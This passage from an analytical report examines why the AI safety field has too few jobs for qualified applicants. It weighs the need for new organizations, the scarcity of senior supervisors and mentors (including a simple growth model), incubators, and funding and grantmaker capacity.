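How fast the field needs to grow depends on the size of the problem and the time left. Hobbhahn compared the 100 to 500 people then working on AI safety with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 who worked on Apollo. If AI safety is about as hard, the field would need to grow roughly a thousandfold, which means growing tenfold every five years to get there by 2040. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, so he preferred tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could grow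 tenfold in four years, but probably not in two. He called this part speculative, and the comparison is loose, since most Manhattan Project workers built and ran industrial plants. But the technical workforce has grown only about 21% a year, and at that rate it takes 12 years to grow tenfold.

People without a job can do independent research on a grant, but Hobbhahn thought this suited only a few of them, and only for a while. Grants were hard to get, people with families or established careers rarely wanted to take the risk, and many people work better in a team. In his experience, women were also less willing than men to work independently. He suspected that many engineers at technology companies would join a safety organization but never quit their jobs to work alone, so they don't show up among the field's job seekers.

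Finally, Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed. Most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. When an organization closed, its staff could apply elsewhere with more experience. Some people worried that new organizations would hire researchers whom the leading AI companies need. He replied that those companies have more money, computing power and prestige, and could probably hire anyone they wanted.

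This is plausible for people whom nobody else would hire, but less so for founders, because someone who can raise money, choose a research direction and manage staff probably has other offers. Failed organizations also use up donations and the time of grantmakers and advisers. Weak organizations may not close, because a nonprofit, unlike a company, can survive without customers for as long as its donors think it is doing good work.

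### Between 2 and 20 people per place

Hobbhahn's best guess was that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as available places. The low end counts only people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, while the high end includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentorship.

So as many as 1,800 of the 2,000 people would need months of guidance. New organizations could employ them only if they also found mentors, though Hobbhahn expected many fairly junior people to be good at mentoring.

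He said he had no solid method for this estimate. He based it on his impressions of Apollo's applicants, people rejected by training programs and employers such as Anthropic, and MATS graduates struggling to find work. He had also talked to people who were hiring. He gave no counts because he wasn't comfortable making that information public. The impressions overlap, since one person could have applied to Apollo, Anthropic and MATS in the same year. They also depend on his judgment that these people could do the work.

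Later figures fit almost any point in his range. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 1.5 applicants for every offer, which is close to the low figure. The hiring manager who regularly saw at least 20 people ready to advance had a ratio close to the high figure, if each round filled one post. But the MATS figure is for a fellowship, and being ready for the next stage of a hiring round is a much lower standard than being ready for the job.

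### Why so few people start organizations

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that ambitious people have more incentive to become researchers than to start organizations, because researchers tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers. He also thinks the field attracts people whose temperament is poorly suited to founding. People who worry about catastrophic risk are often skeptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while founders need to tolerate risk and persuade investors.

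He also blames funders, who he says have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. In 2022, an influential memo warned that mass recruitment would dilute the field's quality. AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Kidd wants AI safety to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. At the 25% annual growth he reports for researchers working in the field, it would grow about sixfold.

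A critic with grantmaking experience replied that dilution is a serious risk. When a field offers money and prestige, the critic argued, people who fall short of its standards learn to imitate those who meet them, which makes good applicants harder to recognize. Kidd answered that programs can raise their standards, and that MATS had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower its own.

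Ajeya Cotra, who then handled Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, replied to Hobbhahn that the foundation had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's career change or PhD. In its experience, seed grants often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Her reply is direct evidence that founders faced an extra hurdle, but it doesn't show that the hurdle was too high.

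The rest of Kidd's case has less support. He described his post as a lot of hot takes and noted his own conflict of interest as a founder. Żurek reviewed the subject in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* and found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information, though she guesses that it could use more. She adds that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually earn through research, so someone who would run an organization well but isn't a researcher may never get the chance.

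### Whether new organizations would do useful work

Some people think the field is short of good research agendas and people who can lead them, rather than organizations. Hobbhahn replied that a new group can spend its first year or so replicating and extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established organizations want to hand over. He also knew many people without leadership experience who he thought could run a team of three to ten. Kidd listed several areas that he believes could take more researchers, including AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Neither estimated how many more people these areas could usefully employ.

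Founding an organization may also require more experience than Hobbhahn and Kidd suppose. A commenter, apparently the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, wrote that founders constantly make hard judgments without a mentor and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He generally recommends founding only after some time in the field, and he struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced cofounder. Apollo may be a counterexample. When someone asked whether it had such a cofounder at the start, another person suggested its chief operating officer, but a third found no earlier AI safety work on that officer's LinkedIn profile.

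Kidd thinks that founding an organization, like research, is best learned by doing. He agrees that strong researchers should start research organizations, but thinks people without research skills could start advocacy groups, training programs and product companies. He expects most startups to fail even when the system is working well. That failure rate is acceptable if the goal is to find a few excellent organizations, but less acceptable if the goal is to give hundreds of people steady work.

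Another commenter objected that the advice to apply to incubators and circulate pitches leads people to copy what already exists. The commenter argued that people should start organizations to work on problems everyone else is neglecting, and that asking around won't reveal what those problems are. Kidd replied that there were only three or four decent-sized organizations evaluating AI models for safety, and that he would welcome copies of the best groups. If the goal is only to employ people who can't find a role, another evaluation group works as well as an organization with an original idea, provided its work is good.

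New organizations could also do harm by speeding up AI development. In 2023, Hobbhahn thought this risk was manageable because an organization with less than about $50 million couldn't train models close to the most advanced ones. Kidd's critic worried about cheaper businesses that build simulated tasks, known as training environments, and sell them to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and expected many more such startups within a year or two.

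Counting organizations doesn't settle whether there are too few, because one can matter more than all the others. Hobbhahn himself mentioned that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI.

The same critic thought the field could grow without new organizations because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others could absorb a great many people, though the critic also expected the consequences to be quite bad at many of these employers. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research organization or training program than by joining one of these companies. That may be true of founders, but it doesn't explain why rejected applicants couldn't work at the large companies. Although those companies hire for safety work, they are among the employers whose rejections troubled Hobbhahn, so their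 capacity to hire may not help the people he had in mind.

### What has started since 2023

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the workforce estimates for 2025, also gives the year each organization started. On his lists, 30 of 70 technical organizations and 20 of 45 non-technical ones date from 2023 or later. The UK's AI Security Institute is on both lists, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000, is listed again as a new advocacy group. Correcting for these leaves 48 new organizations in less than three years. They employed over 430 people, or about 39% of the workforce McAleese counted.

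This gives Hobbhahn's argument some support. By McAleese's estimates, the technical workforce grew by roughly 320 people between 2022 and 2025. New technical organizations employed 243 people in 2025, equal to three-quarters of that growth. The true share is probably lower. If the large AI companies added 300 safety researchers whom McAleese didn't count, for example, the share would be about 40%.

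However, McAleese's list shows no surge in new organizations after Hobbhahn's appeal. It includes 23 technical organizations founded in 2021 and 2022, and 25 founded in 2023 and 2024, though it may be missing some of the newest and smallest.

Most of the new technical organizations were also very small, and half had three people or fewer. Four of them employed 129 of the 243 people: the AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Goodfire (29) and Apollo (19). METR and Apollo evaluate AI models, while Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. In 2023, Hobbhahn singled out two junior researchers as promising enough to deserve generous funding. One of them led Cadenza Labs, which had three people two years later. The other worked on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that is also the focus of Timaeus, which had eight people.

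Governments created some of the largest new employers. Four public bodies in the UK, the EU and the US accounted for 136 of the new positions on the two lists. The other new organizations averaged about seven people each, so employing another 1,000 people would require nearly 150 more of that size. Creating that many at the 2024 pace would take more than six years, although successful organizations would grow in the meantime.

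Hobbhahn also said that in a healthy field, employers would immediately hire at least half of MATS fellows. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Few of the fellows who extended their MATS research in 2024 went straight to technical safety organizations, but most respondents to the small 2025 alumni survey were at a safety organization.

### How many survive

McAleese recorded three closures, none of them among organizations started after 2022. But he searched for organizations in 2025 and could easily have missed a group that opened in 2023 and closed a year later, so his count doesn't show that every newer organization survived. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which introduces an online directory of the field, mentions a "graveyard" of discontinued projects.

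It can be hard to tell whether an organization is active. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor for MATS describes trying to find every AI safety organization in the spring of 2026. Many were just websites that someone had apparently made in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. McAleese counts ten people at the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the contractor found that it has no staff of its own. McAleese's lists also omit Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington with 34 employees. The contractor also collected headcounts and annual spending, which MATS was expected to publish later in 2026.

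Nobody can give a reliable survival rate without better data. Żurek guesses that organizations founded each year number in the low tens, that somewhat fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have any impact. McAleese's dates, which show 16 new organizations in 2023 and 25 in 2024, fit the first guess.

### What incubators report

An incubator helps founders find partners, advice and early funding. Catalyze Impact started one for much the same reasons Hobbhahn gave. In its proposal for the *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, it aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year.

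Eleven organizations took part in the pilot in the winter of 2024–25, so four of them would each have to raise more than $1 million. Soon after the program, Catalyze highlighted three that had raised about $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 from its network of donors. These amounts are far below $1 million, but the year wasn't over, and other participants may have raised more elsewhere. Kidd lists one of the eleven, the hardware security company TamperSec, among startups with venture capital.

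Participants estimated that the program had sped up their work as founders by about 11 months on average. If so, many of them would probably have started an organization anyway, only later. But at least one couldn't imagine their organization existing without Catalyze.

The pilot created few jobs at first. At least seven of the eleven organizations had a single founder, according to Catalyze Impact's published descriptions. Two of those founders, who both wanted to automate safety research with AI agents, then started a new organization together, Coordinal Research. One of them had expected AI systems to make up more than 99% of his earlier company's employees. Such an organization could produce a lot of research and have almost no jobs for rejected applicants.

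Other incubators focus on companies. Seldon Lab runs a 12-week program in San Francisco for very early startups, according to *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of resources for founders. Kidd credits Halcyon Futures with helping to launch at least seven organizations, including Goodfire and Transluce, which also does interpretability research. On McAleese's list, those two employed 44 people in 2025, more than the 15 smallest new technical organizations combined. Kidd doesn't describe what help Halcyon gave, so it's unclear how much of that employment was due to it.

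Training programs produce founders too. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started AI safety organizations, and Apollo came out of MATS. So a shortage of incubators doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of founders. If Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, is right, more than 200 people applied to Catalyze's pilot, but that number doesn't show how many would have run an organization well. Żurek knows of no incubator that has said whether it struggles to find promising founders or has to turn them away. If incubators are turning good founders away, encouraging more people to found organizations won't help much without more money and support for them.

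## The case that senior supervision is the limit

A new organization can employ juniors only if someone experienced has time to direct them, and many employers say they lack such people. On this view, the field is short of supervision capacity, meaning the number of juniors that the available senior people can direct without loss of quality.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, most of them about technical work. He concluded that many talented juniors are entering the field but that technical organizations have too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone doesn't solve this, because each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers.

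The study summarizes Teichman's impressions and gives no counts, so the shortage could have come up in six interviews or in all 23. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field. There were fewer governance interviews, and the main gap they revealed was experience of how government works. Teichman spoke only to employers and funders, who may find it easier to blame a lack of supervisors than to criticize applicants. MATS has a stake in the answer, since the study presents fellowships as a crucial route to hiring and ends with an appeal for donations.

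An earlier MATS study of technical teams drew on 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of 2024. It sorted researchers into three types: Iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda; Connectors, who create new research directions; and Amplifiers, who manage and support research. Organizations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at AI companies most wanted Iterators. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, and the need became strong at around 20 staff.

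In 2024, the shortage of managers was mostly a problem for growing organizations. The smallest ones were generally short of money, and their founders could usually manage the staff themselves. MATS already thought that too few technical staff were moving into management and too few managers were arriving from other fields. By late 2025, it called the shortage of senior people a major bottleneck for technical organizations in general. The problem may have spread as organizations grew, or the findings may have changed because different people took part in each study.

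The two studies also describe somewhat different shortages. The Amplifiers of 2024 mainly needed to manage people and projects, and organizations could often hire them from outside AI safety. The senior researchers of 2025 need to judge which experiments are worth running. People usually learn that over years of research, so employers can't easily recruit such researchers from outside the field.

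Ryan Kidd of MATS gave a similar account in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said hiring managers tell him they have money and clearly need staff, but applicants fall short of their bar. Once a fast-growing organization reaches a certain size, he said, it mainly considers whether a recruit is good enough to justify the extra management work and could soon manage others. Kidd also guided Teichman's study, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

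### How scarce supervision shuts out newcomers

Suppose an organization has one senior researcher who can spend nine hours a week on supervision. A junior needs three of those hours and an experienced researcher needs one. The organization has money for nine salaries but can find only four experienced people. After it hires them, the senior researcher has five hours left, enough for one junior. The other four posts stay empty, even if hundreds of juniors apply.

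A recruit who needs more help than expected takes time from everyone else, so employers look for strong evidence that a person can work independently. Teichman's interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or an endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to academic references because, as one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

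Newcomers rarely have a reference that employers trust. To get one, they usually need to work with an established researcher, and those researchers have little time. Scarce supervision therefore limits both the number of junior jobs and the number of people who can show they deserve one.

Fellowships help with the second problem, though employers disagree about how long they need to watch someone. Some of Teichman's interviewees found three months too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close direction. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

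It is unclear how much trusted references improve selection. In the unsigned website's analysis of MATS's selection, references from AI safety organizations were more closely linked to selection than other references were. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, another page on the site, reports that fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization later got modestly higher ratings from their mentors. But for 59 fellows in one cohort, reviewers' scores alone explained 18.3% of the variation in those ratings, and adding whether a fellow had such a reference did not increase that share.

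This is only weak evidence against relying on references. The comparison used the type of referee but not what the referee wrote, which an employer would also care about, and it covered only people who got into MATS.

### How fast supervision could grow

A hypothetical example illustrates how slowly a field can train its own supervisors. A field starts with 100 supervisors, who each direct three juniors. After three years, a fifth of the 300 juniors become supervisors, while nobody joins from outside and no supervisor leaves. The field then has 160 supervisors, who can direct 480 juniors. Its supervision capacity has grown 60% in three years, or about 17% a year.

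If each supervisor directs *n* juniors and a share *p* of them become supervisors after *T* years, the number of supervisors grows by a factor of (1 + *np*)^(1/*T*) each year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | Growth in three years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6 times | 17% |
| Juniors become supervisors after 18 months | 2.56 times | 37% |
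| Each supervisor directs six juniors | 2.2 times | 30% |
| 40% of juniors become supervisors | 2.2 times | 30% |
| A fifth of the original supervisors leave within three years | 1.4 times | 12% |

Halving the training time matters most, because the new supervisors start training others sooner. Doubling the number of juniors per supervisor has the same effect as doubling the share who become supervisors, since the formula depends only on their product.

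In practice, the share of juniors promoted probably depends on how many each supervisor has. A supervisor with six juniors has less time for each, so a smaller share may learn to lead. If the share promoted fell from 20% to 10%, supervision would again grow by 17% a year. But the field would employ 600 juniors at the start instead of 300, so larger teams could ease the competition for junior jobs without producing senior people any faster.

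Kidd said that managers at OpenAI already direct 10 to 20 people, and he believed that one person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 direct reports. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week. Kidd thinks this is why teams this large want recruits who can quickly become research leads.

The share of juniors who become supervisors is probably the hardest number to estimate, because published alumni figures mostly record where people work. If 5% of juniors became supervisors, supervision would grow by about 5% a year, and if 50% did, it would grow by about 36%. For supervision to match the 21% annual growth of the technical workforce, about 26% of juniors would have to become supervisors after three years. Hobbhahn's goal of tenfold growth every two years would require about 72% of them to do so after only one year.

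The model also leaves out senior people who come from other fields. If 60 of them joined over the three years, the same number the field promoted from within, supervision would grow by 30% a year. Kidd says that the nonprofit FAR AI doubles in size every year and that Anthropic's Alignment Science team triples. Organizations growing this fast must be hiring experienced people or promoting juniors early. But when they hire senior people away from other safety organizations, the field gains no supervisors.

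### Whether juniors can learn to supervise early

Hobbhahn agreed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that mentorship is a huge bottleneck, but he thought the field could produce mentors faster. He pointed out that all senior people were once junior, and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors. Some have managed people in other fields, and others have good research intuitions from the start. If he is right, the three years in the model are too long.

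Some evidence suggests that people learn to mentor by doing it. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS mentors improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average, presumably by their own estimates, and many listed mentoring experience as a benefit of the program. Hobbhahn went from MATS fellow to head of Apollo, and by late 2024 he was one of the advisers who rated MATS's prospective mentors. But Kidd counts him among the field's few prodigies, so his career doesn't show what most juniors could do.

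Hobbhahn argues that little is lost by letting people try. That may be true for the juniors themselves, but an employer is choosing between a poorly supervised recruit and an empty post. Leaving the post empty may do less harm if a weak project would use up senior people's time.

Hobbhahn also pointed out that many capable mentors have full-time jobs at AI companies. They have plenty of computing power, strong colleagues and high salaries, so mentoring many newcomers doesn't seem very exciting to them, even when it would do more good. He hoped that new organizations would give people more places to learn and practice mentoring.

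Some company researchers do mentor newcomers now. MATS's *Summer 2026*, for example, lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups working with fellows. But some of the most valuable mentors are still short of time. Kidd named Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, as probably the strongest influence on new research directions at MATS, and said in January 2026 that Hubinger didn't have time to mentor in the next program.

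### The mentors MATS turned away

MATS turns away many would-be mentors, which suggests that senior people are not scarce in every sense. For the winter of 2024–25, it received 87 applications from would-be mentors, who together asked for 223 fellows. It planned to take 80 fellows and accepted 38 mentors, or 44% of applicants. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor, and a reader counted 55 mentors on the program's website, which would be about 48%.

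In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

His figures for growth in mentor applications don't agree. In November 2025, he said applications were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and two months later he said on the podcast that the factor might be around 1.5. The rise from 87 to 115 applications in about half a year would be a factor of roughly 1.75 a year if it continued. All three rates are well above the 25% a year by which he says the number of working researchers is growing. Some of the growth in applications may come from publicity, because he also said MATS had recently held its first open round of mentor applications.

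A low acceptance rate doesn't mean the rejected mentors were bad at supervising. For winter 2024–25, twelve advisers from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those with an average rating of at least 7, plus some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It chose these cutoffs partly to get about 80 fellows, so it might have accepted more mentors if it had more places.

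The ratings also reflected what the advisers thought of each person's research direction. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants working on oversight and control, but only 7 of the 24 working on interpretability. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker, or the advisers may have thought the field needed less of that work. One researcher complained that MATS had dropped mentors who worked on the most important technical problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, that both did important research, and that the decision had been difficult.

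Still, the supply of mentors who met the standard was limited. Some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so MATS gave more fellows to other mentors and added mentors from its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its target, despite the requests for 223.

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, MATS gained mentors much faster than fellows. It went from 60 fellows and 15 mentors, or four fellows per mentor, to 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 per mentor. The change is smaller if the 2026 mentor count includes every member of teams that mentor jointly. But a program running out of mentors would normally assign more fellows to each one.

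Finding mentors for a fellowship is easier than finding supervisors for permanent staff. In its autumn 2026 round, MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow for about ten weeks. MATS provides an office and housing, and a third party pays the fellows. An employer has to pay and direct its staff for years. A researcher could mentor two fellows in each of three programs a year but have room to hire only one of the six. Recruiting more mentors might therefore increase the number of trained job seekers faster than the number of jobs.

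### Teams with supervisors but no posts

Supervision isn't the limit everywhere. Teichman found that some larger, well-established organizations clearly had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't grow because of internal rules on headcount. He didn't name these organizations or say how many there were. Training more supervisors wouldn't create jobs there until the organizations approved more posts.

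Large AI companies also have senior staff whose teams rarely hire newcomers. Some of these teams put safety research into production, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make a model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly staff these teams with their own engineers, who already know the systems and usually have years of industry experience. A fellow with unusual expertise, for example in evaluating language models, has a better chance of joining a research team.

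### Research managers

Senior people's time goes further when someone else does part of their work. Research managers at MATS meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. They track progress, coordinate projects and help fellows who get stuck, while the mentor provides the specialist knowledge.

In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of research management and gaining four productive hours. If those four hours were spread over the whole ten-week program, they are less than half the minimum time another fellow would need. If mentors gained four hours a week, each could take four more fellows. The median mentor valued the help at $3,000, so a research manager who cost $30,000 per program would have to support ten such mentors to justify the expense by this measure alone. The $3,000 doesn't include the benefit to fellows.

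Employers can split the job in a similar way. Kidd said that people who are both great managers and experienced researchers are very hard to hire, and that Google separates research management from people management. In 2024, several growing organizations told MATS that few people had both research vision and a willingness to compromise, so they looked mainly for people with strong soft skills and left research direction to their existing leaders.

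Suppose research managers in the model allow each supervisor to direct four juniors instead of three. The field immediately gains 100 junior places, and if the same share of juniors become supervisors, supervision grows by about 22% a year instead of 17%. Research management would also employ people who are better at organizing than at research. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called these Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

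Research managers can't fully replace senior researchers, though. Teichman described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It is the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. A manager may keep a project on schedule without noticing that it isn't worth doing.

### Whether AI reduces the need for juniors

AI could make supervision scarcer by changing how senior people spend their time. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving toward AI agents that write entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, whereas junior engineers often accepted it and someone later had to rewrite it.

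The organizations thought they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the daily work of running experiments.

If each supervisor in the model gave two juniors' work to AI agents, each would have one junior left, and the field would have 100 junior places instead of 300. Supervision would grow by about 6% a year because fewer people would be learning to lead. Each employer would save money and supervision time immediately, but the field would have fewer senior people later.

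AI could also have the opposite effect. Juniors who can ask an AI system for help may need less time from senior staff, and those who direct several agents get early practice at planning and checking work. Kidd thinks young people have a strong chance of finding work because they have used the newest tools constantly. He also said some companies now allow AI assistants in coding interviews, which suggests they still want to hire programmers but are testing different skills.

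In January 2026, Kidd still described Iterators as the type everyone most wanted to hire, though he expected Amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two. MATS's latest cohort, in summer 2026, also shows no drop in demand for people who run experiments. It was the largest so far, and most offers went to people who had chosen the empirical track. But mentors who welcome a fellow for three months may not want to employ a junior permanently.

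Employers' forecasts may also be wrong. The people MATS interviewed for a 2024 study disagreed about what the field would need. When a reader asked how well the study had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the study's predictions seemed to have been right in direction.

Job advertisements don't yet show whether AI has reduced junior hiring. The June 2026 count at eight organizations found about eight senior roles for each early-career one. That ratio fits the forecast, but it also fits a long-standing shortage of supervisors, since 80,000 Hours' job board already had relatively few posts for beginners in the years up to early 2025.

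A count on a single day also overstates the senior share of hiring if senior jobs take longer to fill. If senior posts stay open for six months and early-career posts for two, 32 senior and four early-career advertisements would mean about five senior hires and two early-career hires a month. That is fewer than three senior hires for each early-career one, compared with eight advertisements to one. A second count at the same eight organizations, in a year or two, could show whether the early-career share is falling.

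## The case that money and grantmakers are the limit

Most employers on the 80,000 Hours job board depend largely on grants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). They therefore need funding before they can hire, however many good applicants and supervisors they have. People who blame funding for the lack of jobs may mean that donors give too little in total, that foundations have too few grantmakers (the people who assess projects and decide which to fund), or that the largest funder refuses to support whole kinds of work.

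These explanations predict different results when new money arrives. If total funding is the limit, employers have already had to turn away good candidates, and new donations should soon create jobs for them. If grantmakers are scarce, the money should go unspent at foundations. If senior supervisors are scarce, foundations can give the money away, but it should go unspent at organizations that can't fill their posts. If the largest funder's restrictions are the limit, even a small independent donor should be able to create jobs in the areas that funder avoids.

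### The shortage of 2023

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did a large charitable fund that depended on its founders' money. This soon affected the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on AI and other catastrophic risks and was already struggling with rapid growth. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

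Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, described the strain on it in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The fund's managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and many soon left to concentrate on their main work. The median applicant waited 29 days for a reply. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, and each decision became harder because applicants had fewer other funders they could apply to.

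By August 2023, the fund was short of money too. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) wrote that the fund wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, including $200,000 on its own operations. They expected individual donors to give about $700,000. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had promised to match other donations two to one, up to $3.5 million. That would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million.

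Some capable people went without work because of this gap. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said many of the grants it couldn't afford were for MATS participants who wanted to continue their research. He thought these applications were better than usual and couldn't wait long. Another manager wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had assessed, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. These applicants had research plans and approval from someone qualified to judge them, and lacked only money.

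Within about two weeks the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution, and Zhang no longer expected it to be very short of money over the next six months. By late December, donors had used up the whole $3.5 million match, according to *EA Funds organisational update*.

It was harder to hire managers, because people who could judge research usually preferred to do it. Bergal had tried taking on people she considered weaker, but she didn't trust their summaries and ended up reading the applications herself. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, said that busy managers relied on their networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. A shortage of grantmakers' time can therefore exclude newcomers even when a fund has money left.

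### What a hundred more researchers would cost

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover salaries, computing power, an office and other costs. At that price, 100 more researchers would cost $10 million to $30 million a year.

Hobbhahn thought that the main funders gave "high double-digit millions" a year to AI safety in 2023. If they gave $80 million, 100 more researchers would have taken between an eighth and three-eighths of it, or $10 million to $30 million. Even the low end is about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund granted in total in the year to March 2023.

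Spending has grown greatly since then. The table combines earlier estimates from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* with Hobbhahn's figure and newer ones from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The rows don't all cover the same donors, so the true growth is larger than the table shows.

| Year | Spending on AI safety | Donors included |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All |
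| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruist donors |
| 2023 | High tens of millions | Main funders |
| 2025 | Over $400 million | Coefficient Giving only |
| 2026 (planned) | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving only |

A hundred more researchers would now cost 1% to 3% of what Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend in a year, and a thousand would cost 10% to 30%. An overall shortage of money is therefore a much weaker explanation for the lack of jobs in 2026 than it was in 2023.

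However, the starter package covers only one year. Funding 100 people for five years would cost $50 million to $150 million, and that estimate holds only if fairly junior groups can direct themselves.

It's also unclear how much of the new money pays for jobs. Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025 came to about $360,000 for each of the 1,110 people McAleese counted in the field that year, and many of them worked for companies or governments that don't need grants. His count misses many people, but a lot of the money probably went to computing power, training programs and other costs.

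### How few people give the money away

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and was about to join Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Counting program leaders, advisers and people in related positions would raise the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

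If 45 people direct $1 billion a year, they handle an average of about $22 million each. Some handle much more. Jake Mendel wrote in November 2025 that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators and would give over $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator (*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*).

Mendel told readers that if his team wasn't doing something they wanted it to do, there was a good chance the team lacked the capacity to think about it or the expertise to recognize good proposals. Hazell regularly saw proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly, even though they were probably good enough to fund. If he is right, some people go unfunded for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work or the amount of money available.

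Grantmakers also spend time creating projects. They may notice that nobody is doing an important task, look for someone who could lead an organization to do it, and help that person start. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that this takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals or renewing grants. To make time for it, his team closed an open call for governance proposals. This change may produce better organizations, but it removes a route to funding for people who have their own ideas and aren't on a grantmaker's list of possible founders.

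The best evidence that staff are the limit is that Mendel's team tripled in size within a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024. He thought the quality of the grants had stayed about the same. If the team had been short of money, a larger staff would have had to divide the same budget. But the foundation may have decided to spend more and hired people to do so. The team had announced a $40 million call for research proposals in February 2025, so its budget and staff were growing together.

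Other teams have grown quickly too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Żurek guesses that foundations may not be able to grow much faster without making worse decisions, though none has said so.

One more grantmaker could fund jobs for many people. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct over $30 million in the first year. At Hobbhahn's figures for the cost of a researcher, that would pay for 100 to 300 researchers for a year. This is an upper limit on new jobs, because much of the money would go to other costs or to people who already have jobs, and the grantmaker would have to find that many good researchers and people to supervise them.

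### Why foundations can't find grantmakers

Coefficient Giving often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to. Mendel said that when it offered him his job, it had no other candidates left. The technical team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather stay in research. He expected the team to lower its hiring bar slightly, but thought lowering it a lot would do long-term harm. He admitted this might be the wrong choice.

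The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Muehlhauser, complained that appeals like this attract thousands of smart applicants whom the employer then rejects. Hazell had told him that foundations mainly needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six years of experience, and Alexander thought the advertisement should have said so. Muehlhauser disagreed that applicants needed that much experience, because several people on his team had joined straight from university and soon directed large sums. But he could hire only a limited number of such recruits without more experienced managers, so part of the shortage of grantmakers is a shortage of senior supervision at the foundations.

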